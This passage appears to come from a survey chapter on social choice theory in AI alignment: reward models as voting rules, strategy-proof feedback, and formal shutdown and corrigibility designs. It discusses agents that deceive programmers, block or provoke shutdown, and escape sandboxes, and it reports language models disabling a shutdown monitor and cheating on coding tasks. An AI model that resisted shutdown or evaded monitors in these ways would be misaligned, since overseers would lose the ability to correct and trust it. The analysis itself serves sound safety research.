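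Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because independence of irrelevant alternatives compares society's rankings under different lists of preferences, and Harsanyi considered only one list. Harsanyi's theorem is now a standard justification for adding up utilities. For example, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it to support training AI systems to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities.

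Each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit, and if we multiply Ann's function by ten, her weight falls to a tenth of what it was. So we can't tell from the weights whose interests count for more unless we have some other way to compare Ann's unit with Bob's.

It is also questionable whether society's preferences should satisfy independence, the axiom about lotteries, as Peter Diamond argued in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, many of us think tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But if society is indifferent about who gets it, independence implies that the coin toss is no better than either outcome.

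### Escaping the theorem by dropping an axiom

One way to escape Arrow's theorem is to drop unrestricted domain. Suppose colleagues are choosing an office temperature. Each has an ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. The median voter's ideal wins, because majorities prefer it both to anything colder and to anything warmer.

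Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle are therefore not single-peaked, whatever order we put the options in. We can also see this directly, because if preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, but in the cycle each option is somebody's last choice.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow's independence condition excludes information about how strongly people prefer x to y. We could replace it with a weaker condition that lets society's ranking of x and y depend on everyone's utilities for them. Ranking options by total utility then satisfies all the conditions.

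Arrow resisted this because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if we measure each person's utility on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale but can't compare scales between people. To escape it, we need to make those comparisons, and no amount of data about each person's choices between lotteries lets us do that.

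### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen published another impossibility theorem in 1970, about rights. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd most wants Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go to waste.

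Suppose Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether they read the book themselves or nobody does. Prude's right means that society prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it. Lewd's right means that society prefers Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society does too, which makes every option worse than some other option.

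Sen proved that no rule can always yield a best option while satisfying unrestricted domain, Pareto and a condition that gives each of at least two people the right to decide between at least one pair of options. His proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding information about the strength of preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility.

Sen was inclined to weaken Pareto, arguing that Prude's wish to control what Lewd reads needn't count. Another response keeps Pareto but weakens the condition on rights by letting people trade their rights away, so that Prude reads the book in exchange for Lewd's not reading it. I find Sen's response more persuasive for rights meant to protect people, since people can be pressured into giving such rights up.

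The authority to switch off a machine is a right of this sort. If only one person has it, it doesn't conflict with Pareto, because a rule that always follows that person's preferences satisfies both conditions. But if two people have authority over different decisions, and each has strong views about the other's, an agent that defers to both could face Sen's cycle.

### Honest ballots and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

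All of this assumes that people report their preferences honestly. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when voters may have any ranking, a rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

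Under the Borda count, a voter can benefit from misreporting their preferences. Suppose three voters rank four options as ABCD, DABC and BACD, and a first place is worth three points, a second two and a third one. A wins with 7 points, ahead of B with 6, D with 3 and C with 2. The third voter prefers B to A. If this voter reports BCDA instead, A drops to 5 points and B wins with 6.

This is an impossibility result about honesty in reporting preferences rather than beliefs. It doesn't apply where people can be paid for their reports, and proper scoring rules use payments to make honest forecasts optimal.

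Single-peaked preferences avoid this impossibility, as they do Arrow's. If the colleagues each report an ideal temperature and the office adopts the median, nobody gains by lying. Someone who wants it warmer than the median can change the result only by reporting a temperature below the median, which would make the office colder.

### Reward models as voting rules

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to human raters' judgments, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When raters disagree, the fitting procedure combines their conflicting judgments into a single set of rewards. We can therefore treat it as a voting rule and test it against the axioms of social choice.

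Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that if each answer can be assigned any reward, Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. At the best fit, each answer's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equals the share of such comparisons it actually wins. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted chances, so the rewards rank answers by how often raters preferred them. The misreport that got B elected would therefore also give B the highest reward. Like the Borda count, these reward models are sensitive to near-duplicates, so adding paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of others.

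The Borda count does satisfy Pareto. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes rewards from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each rater's preferences also have this form. They proved that every method that minimizes a loss function from a broad convex class, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss, violates Pareto for some set of raters. Such methods also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some reward function can do so. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

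*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one rater. Here is a version with numbers. The rater scores an answer by adding half its first feature to its second. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and the rater prefers c to b. We then fit a reward function whose two weights must have squares that sum to 1. Comparisons with a involve much larger differences than the comparison of b with c, so they dominate the fit, which puts almost all the weight on the first feature. The reward for c is then about −0.01, below b's reward of 0.

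With several raters, no explicit limit on the weights is needed. If raters disagree about a comparison, any large difference in reward produces a large loss on one side's labels, which keeps the weights small.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also showed that Pareto holds for weighted sums of features if the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in uniformly distributed directions, but majority consistency can fail even then.

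Pareto can be violated only when raters are unanimous, and large numbers of raters seldom are. Violations matter more if the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy interpret their model. An answer could then be worse than another by every principle and still get a higher reward.

Some methods do satisfy the axioms. Ge and colleagues gave one that fills society's ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a weighted sum of features can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It satisfies both axioms, but it isn't a loss function that developers could plug into their existing training. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's reward depart from the weighted sum by a small correction, and found the smallest total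 correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections can't be extended to unseen answers, so a practical reward model can't use them. A variant designed to work without them had a modest 16 percent fewer violations than Bradley–Terry fitting on one dataset of human preferences.

### Training without a single ranking

Nash learning from human feedback does not produce a social ordering. It seeks a language model whose answers raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the resulting probability distribution over answers is a "maximal lottery", a concept already known in social choice theory. For Condorcet's cycle, this lottery gives each option a probability of one third.

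Nash learning can violate monotonicity, which requires that an answer never becomes less likely because a rater moves it up. In practice, developers add a penalty for departing from the original model. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) proved that Nash learning is monotone for all possible sets of preferences exactly when the weight on this penalty is at least 3/8, or 1/8 if raters rank all the answers. The method's developers used 0.008 in their reported experiments. In one case built from real raters' rankings and a real model's initial probabilities, moving an answer up cut its probability from 0.59 to 0.45.

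They also examined direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO is always monotone, but it violates positive involvement, which requires that adding a rater who ranks an answer first never makes that answer less likely. Adding one such rater cut an answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27.

To find out how common such cases are, Holliday and colleagues looked at sets of rankings in which a single rater could change some answer's probability by at least one percentage point. With a standard setting for DPO, 14 to 20 percent of these sets contained a violation of positive involvement or of its counterpart for raters who put an answer last. Almost all the violations they found mathematically also occurred when they trained actual models with DPO.

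### Strategy-proof learning from feedback

Raters who care how a model behaves may have reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can make the model trained by one existing method much worse by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, the model is almost worthless to the raters as a whole.

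But strategy-proof methods can also give poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. A dictator's favourite answer may be bad for everyone else, and a method that only chooses between two fixed answers may have only bad ones to choose from.

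They then weakened both the domain and the requirement of strict strategy-proofness. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature, much as the office did with temperatures. It also allows for errors in the estimates. The model must be able to adjust each feature independently. Under this and some further assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

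Wojtowicz and colleagues studied random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. It is strategy-proof because a rater's report matters only when that rater is chosen. They also proved that if raters never choose by mistake and the training questions are representative of those in use, ordinary training on pooled comparisons is equivalent to random dictatorship and is strategy-proof.

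The equivalence result is compatible with the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the two concern different uses of the feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered models that maximize an estimate of welfare, which a rater can distort by exaggerating. In the equivalence result, the model chooses between answers with probabilities fitted to how often raters preferred each, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

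Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where preferences didn't follow this pattern.

Detecting the pattern takes more information than raters usually provide. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population.

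## The five shutdown conditions of 2015 and designs that try to meet them

Soares and colleagues gave an agent one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down. If shutting down yields too little utility, the agent has a reason to stop people from using its off button, and if it yields too much, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button. The difficulty of weighing the two functions is similar to one that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle, which is how much one person's utility should count against another's.

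### The model and the conditions

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did and takes a second action. The first action can affect how likely the programmers are to press the button.

The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, which the programmers must build from two parts. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt to describe what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues took U_S as given but warned that it is hard to write. For example, an agent running a construction project might endanger people if it stopped controlling its heavy machinery the moment someone pressed the shutdown button.

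They required U to meet at least five conditions:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

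### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest candidate for U equals U_N if the button stays unpressed. If the programmers press it, U equals some number s when the agent shuts down and a lower number when it doesn't. This satisfies condition 1 for any s. By the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, U_S alone would also represent the same preferences for any s, but the choice of s matters once U_S and U_N are parts of the same function.

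Theorem 1 concerns an action, such as deceiving the programmers, that reduces normal utility somewhat and makes them less likely to press the button. If s is low enough, the agent prefers this action to its default one. By Theorem 2, if s is high enough, the agent will give up some normal utility to make a press more likely.

To prove both, let v be the normal utility of the default action if the button stays unpressed, and let q be the probability that it does. Meddling costs c and changes the probability of a press by d. The default action has expected utility qv + (1 − q)s. An action that makes a press less likely has expected utility (q + d)(v − c) + (1 − q − d)s. The difference is d(v − c − s) − qc, so the agent prefers to prevent a press exactly when

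s < (v − c) − qc/d.

The same calculation shows that it prefers to cause a press exactly when

s > (v − c) + qc/d.

Suppose the default action leaves a 0.5 chance of a press and has a value of 10 if the button stays unpressed. Meddling lowers that value to 9 and moves the chance of a press to 0.1 or 0.9. Then v − c is 9 and qc/d is 1.25, so the agent prevents a press if shutdown is worth less than 7.75 and causes one if it is worth more than 10.25. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three values of s.

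| Payoff for shutdown | Default | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

The safe range for s narrows as the agent loses less utility by meddling. If meddling loses it 0.1, s must lie between 9.775 and 10.025, and if meddling loses it 0.01, between 9.9775 and 10.0025. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe value left is 10, the utility the agent gets if nobody presses the button. More capable agents will probably find ways to meddle that lose them less utility, so the margin for error is likely to shrink as agents improve.

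Even a perfect choice of s stops being right when the agent's prospects change. If luck raises the value of the agent's normal work from 10 to 50, the agent has a reason to prevent a button press. If the value falls to 2, it has a reason to cause one. Thornley later derived a more general version of this dilemma from conditions on an agent's preferences.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, had proposed a way to keep the two payoffs equal automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent whose button someone has pressed gets U_S plus a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

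f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Here E is the expected value given the agent's first action and whether anyone presses the button. The first term adds the normal utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility, E[U_N | unpressed, a], whether or not someone presses the button.

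In the numerical example, the default action now scores 10 and both kinds of meddling score 9, whatever they do to the probability of a press. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change that probability. It also satisfies condition 1, because f doesn't depend on the second action, so it can't affect the choice to shut down.

But the agent now chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it places no value on being able to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button would lower normal utility by 0.01. Leaving this feature out would lower shutdown utility by 1,000 if someone did press it. The agent leaves it out, because f rises to offset the loss of 1,000. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the first reduction is and however large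 the second, so the design fails condition 4.

Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged, but its agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles as a result. The version they studied fails because its agent behaves exactly like a maximizer of U_N until someone presses the button. Such an agent won't use resources to maintain a shutdown mechanism that has no value under U_N, even though condition 4 requires it to. Read strictly, conditions 4 and 5 therefore contradict each other whenever obedient sub-agents require more resources than disobedient ones. Soares and colleagues recognized this tension and asked how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. Without a limit, the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

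Utility indifference also violates conditions 2 and 3, in a way that Theorems 1 and 2 don't cover. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. More generally, the agent has an incentive to arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button. If a mechanism would press the button after heads, the agent has an incentive to remove the mechanism.

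The arm makes an unpressed button evidence of heads without making heads more likely. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened without a press might work better than conditioning on there being no press.

### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) attributed part of the failure to the 2015 model, which places the utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage such a function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman placed the agent's reward function inside the world, where the agent or anything else might alter it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function then has a reason to preserve that function, including the part that governs shutdown.

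Holtman's agent receives its compensation when someone presses the button. The amount is the normal reward it could have earned from then on, minus the reward it can now expect from shutting down. This also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example. After tails, the agent could have earned nothing more from normal work, so a press brings it no compensation for the missing 10.

Holtman tested the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards. Electric cars are always worth 1 each. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and lobby to change when people press the button. Without the correction, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With the correction, it did not lobby at any strength Holtman tested, and it switched to electric cars as soon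 as people pressed the button.

Holtman proved that the agent acts exactly like a normal-reward agent before a button press and exactly like a shutdown-reward agent after it, which corresponds to conditions 5 and 1, respectively. The proof assumes that these agents always keep their reward functions intact, and that neither the rewards nor the rest of the world depends on which reward function is installed. A more complicated correction removes the assumption about the rest of the world.

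The assumption that the reward function stays intact is a strong one. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars to delete the correction. The agent refused an offer of four cars and accepted an offer of six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A large penalty also lets someone extort cars from the agent by threatening to alter the reward function, even if the threat isn't very credible.

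Conditions 2 and 3 hold only if interfering with the button uses up resources. The simulated agent was indifferent to pressing or disabling the button when this left car production unchanged, and took either action when it raised production by 1 percent. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that interfering with it uses up substantial resources.

For condition 4, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents in an unpredictable world will prefer sub-agents they can stop and redirect. But nothing in the car-factory agent's rewards requires this. Suppose it builds a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The shutdown reward penalizes only complete cars, so the agent gains nothing by making this sub-agent stoppable.

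Holtman added a sixth condition, that the agent must maintain the equipment it will need to shut down properly. The corrected agent failed this condition because it wouldn't give up one petrol car to save the equipment for making electric cars, which it would need only after a press. Holtman fixed this by adding a large penalty to the normal reward whenever the agent's prospects after a press fall below some minimum. The penalty eases the conflict over protecting the shutdown mechanism by changing what the agent maximizes before a press, so the proof of condition 5 concerns the normal reward with the penalty included.

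Holtman reports a later example of an agent that provably satisfies all six conditions but is still less corrigible than we would like. This example suggests that Soares and colleagues were right to leave their list open to additions.

### Turner's impossibility result

A shutdown button allows only one correction. Programmers may also want to redirect an agent in ways they haven't thought of yet. *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* discusses a small example in which Alex Turner studied this broader requirement ("VNM" stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern).

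The agent moves between three states, A, B and C, and its reward depends on where it is after ten steps. People are about to correct the agent by giving it a new policy that leads to one of these states, but it can disable the correction first and then go to any of the three. Turner calls an agent strictly corrigible to a correction if disabling the correction is never optimal, and weakly corrigible if allowing it is optimal, even if disabling it is equally good.

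Suppose the reward depends only on the final state, which can be A, B or C. If the agent disables the correction, it gets the highest of the three rewards. If it accepts a correction that leads to A, it gets A's reward. Strict corrigibility would therefore require A's reward to be higher than the highest of the three, which is impossible. Weak corrigibility requires only that A's reward tie for the highest. To be weakly corrigible to all three corrections, the agent must have a constant reward function, which gives it no reason to prefer any action.

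The reward could instead depend on whether the agent disabled the correction. If every corrected state is worth more than every state reached by disabling, the agent accepts all three corrections. But if people would correct the agent only if it manipulated them into doing so, an agent that values corrected states above uncorrected ones will manipulate them.

One participant in the discussion proposed compensating the agent at the moment of correction, as Holtman does, so that it would gain nothing by disabling the correction or manipulating people. Turner replied that manipulation would still be tied for optimal, so the agent wouldn't be strictly corrigible.

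Turner proved the result only for this environment, and it depends heavily on the assumption that rewards attach to final states. A utility function over whole histories can give a low value to any history in which the agent disables the correction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this because they don't restrict what counts as an outcome. Turner considered such a function but found it "hacky", because it picks out the bad action directly. Designers would find this hard to do for an agent with many ways to avoid correction, including some they hadn't thought of.

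### The corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) gives a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without having to list the ways an agent could prevent an update. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that the goal survives every update sent through designated channels would not change the agent's best actions. An agent with such a goal has no reason to avoid or seek updates, including shutdown.

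The first step is to let the agent refuse any update without penalty. If it still had its original goal, it would then have no reason to give anything up to prevent updates some other way. The second step is to replace that goal with a new one. For each action, the agent gets a reward equal to the value it predicts the action would have for the original goal if it refused updates. It gets this reward whether it actually refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

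Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10 to it. It has a 0.5 chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way, and shutting down is worth 0. It can block any request by taking a detour that reduces its payoff by 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Detour and refuse | 9 | 9 |
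| Detour and accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Under the new goal, the best action is to go straight to the target and accept any request. The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. In the coin example, an agent that imagines refusing every request expects 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build the arm.

The new goal is also myopic, meaning the agent cares only about the reward for its current action. Any long-term planning happens in the predictions. This matters because an agent that cared about future rewards would have a reason to preserve its goal until it received them.

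Hudson's main theorem is that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original one places no value on which goals the agent has. If we also assume that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has when it acts, the new goal does as well as the original would have, as measured by the original, until the first update request. This assumption could fail if people treat corrigible agents differently, although Hudson expects people to be more cooperative with them. As with Holtman's layer, an action that prevents updates can still tie for best if it loses the agent no value, so engineers would have to make interference lose it at least a little.

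Hudson says that the transformation satisfies conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and extends it to cover condition 4. The extended version lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating agents that aren't corrigible. The proof assumes a known set of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests approximating this set, in the short term, with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Condition 4 therefore again requires designers to list bad actions.

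Two of Hudson's other results come close to a characterization theorem. First, under the same assumption about the effects of actions, no corrigible goal performs better than the transformed one. Second, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every interruptible goal must be myopic and reward actions regardless of their results. A goal is interruptible if the possibility that an update will cut an action short never changes which action is best. These theorems rule out many alternatives, but Hudson notes that they don't show that the transformation is the only possible design.

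Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of tiles. In the first, an agent has to cross tiles that may send shutdown signals, either through a designated channel or outside it. Separate buttons disable the two kinds of signal, and the agent should disable only the undesignated kind. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained by a standard method almost never did, even if they got extra rewards for updates or had no way to refuse them.

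In the second gridworld, an agent gets rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit that is under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. It should pick fruit as if there were no updates, but accept any update it receives. The transformation came closest to this behaviour. Large rewards for accepting updates did about as well overall, but sometimes led the agent to pass up ripe fruit beside it to seek an update.

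Hudson also tried describing the transformed goal in prompts to three language models. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the original goal and 1 percent of the time with the transformed one. They still tried to cheat in 92 percent of cases. This is expected, since the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its initial goal.

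Engineers have to give the agent a way to refuse shutdown without penalty. This is one risk, because the agent can refuse shutdown this way if training fails to replace its original goal.

### Making shutdown the goal

All these designs try to make the agent neutral about its off button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead drops condition 3 and proposes an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. To get useful work from it, people would block its access to shutdown, for instance by keeping the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer to remove the obstacles in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal would also act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

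Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to reward in training. An AI whose goal is to shut down also stops pursuing that goal once it succeeds. By contrast, an AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips may keep using resources after it has made them, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded.

The obvious objection, from Theorem 2, is that an agent whose only goal is shutdown may threaten or harm people until they turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could then change its environment and try again. For example, people could respond to misbehaviour by shutting the AI down slowly, first reducing its computing power until it could do nothing to speed up the process. The AI would then reach its goal sooner by doing its work. This helps if the early misbehaviour is mild, such as producing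 disturbing pictures, but is much less reassuring if the AI's first successful strategy does serious damage, because turning it off afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

The AI might also build other AIs that don't seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be careful about this, for the same reasons that people are careful about building AIs. But people have to live with the AIs they build, while an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to worry about what its creations do after it shuts down.

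They also concede that their AI may not be corrigible even if it is shutdownable, because it might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can quickly escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. For example, people worried about unrestricted web access can set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it.

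Conitzer states an informal theorem that people who follow this approach will never create a dangerous AI. It describes each AI by a list of its capabilities. For every dangerous list, there must be a lower one for which four assumptions hold:

- Any AI with at least the lower level of capability can break out of the inner sandbox.
- People will test an AI between the lower and the dangerous levels before they try anything more powerful.
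- That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- People will then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is short. Before anyone could build a dangerous AI, they would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped. Almost all the difficulty is in the assumptions, and Conitzer presents the theorem mainly as a way to make them explicit. The first assumption requires people to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second fails if capabilities jump too far between tests. The third is that the AI has the goal it was meant to have and doesn't put off shutting down, perhaps to finish its secondary task or to launch other AIs that will make sure it stays off.

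The fourth is about the developers, who have no use for an AI that keeps turning itself off. Conitzer worries that they would respond by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI resumed its tasks.

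## The off-switch game and other definitions built on a human's decision

The designs in the previous section make an agent neutral about its off button or give it a reason to seek shutdown. The agent doesn't learn anything from a button press in any of these designs. But people usually turn a machine off because it is doing something they don't want, so an agent that wants what they want, but isn't sure what that is, can treat the press as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a small game to find out when such an agent would leave its off switch alone.

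### Why a robot would wait for permission

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff equals the human's.

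Suppose the human lets the robot act exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average is therefore at least as high as the averages for acting and for switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The inequality is strict if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because waiting avoids losses that acting would cause and keeps gains that switching off would give up.

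For example, let U be 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 2 on average and waiting yields 6. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which is 6 − 10e. This falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4, and above that the robot does better by acting without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal, the robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. If it were 95 percent sure the action was good, it would defer only to someone who erred less than 5 percent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot does better to act than to wait when the good actions the human would wrongly block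 are worth more, on average, than the harm she would rightly prevent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the human is a toddler in a self-driving car, the first term is tiny, so the car has no reason to offer her an off switch.

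Making the robot very uncertain about U makes it more willing to defer, but also worse at its job. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss in performance grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. At the other extreme, a robot that is certain of U defers only if the human never errs.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that has to estimate people's utilities from their stated preferences. If people reason imperfectly, the robot will defer to them only if it is uncertain about those utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that people may look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may choose differently the next time. A robot that assumes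 her preferences are complete will mistake this for an error and have less reason to defer to her.

### When asking isn't worth it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines the assumptions of both results.

One assumption is that the robot learns what the human actually prefers. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it yields 40 on average. Asking first yields 40.5, because Alice would refuse one time in ten, avoiding an average loss of 5 each time. If Rob mishears her answer with probability m, asking yields 40.5 − 41m, so booking without asking is better once m is just over 1.2 percent.

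Good's theorem also assumes an expected utility maximizer. Some alternative theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes and drop independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate. Agents that follow these theories sometimes refuse free evidence because it might mislead them. One of Neth's referees suggested not building such agents. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their agents to be too.

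Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its hardware can fail. Neth proved in other work that an agent with any doubt that it will conditionalize should sometimes reject free information, but this doesn't show that it should typically do so in decisions about an off switch.

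Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a more basic limitation themselves. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it has another source, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the numerical example, a robot that could find out U on its own would get 6, more than it would get by waiting for a human who makes any mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore calls deference "hostage to the information architecture".

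### A robot with a sign error

The theorem shows that deferring is best according to the robot's own estimate of U, so it is reassuring only if that estimate starts from a sound model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the model is unsound. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory that includes the off-switch game.

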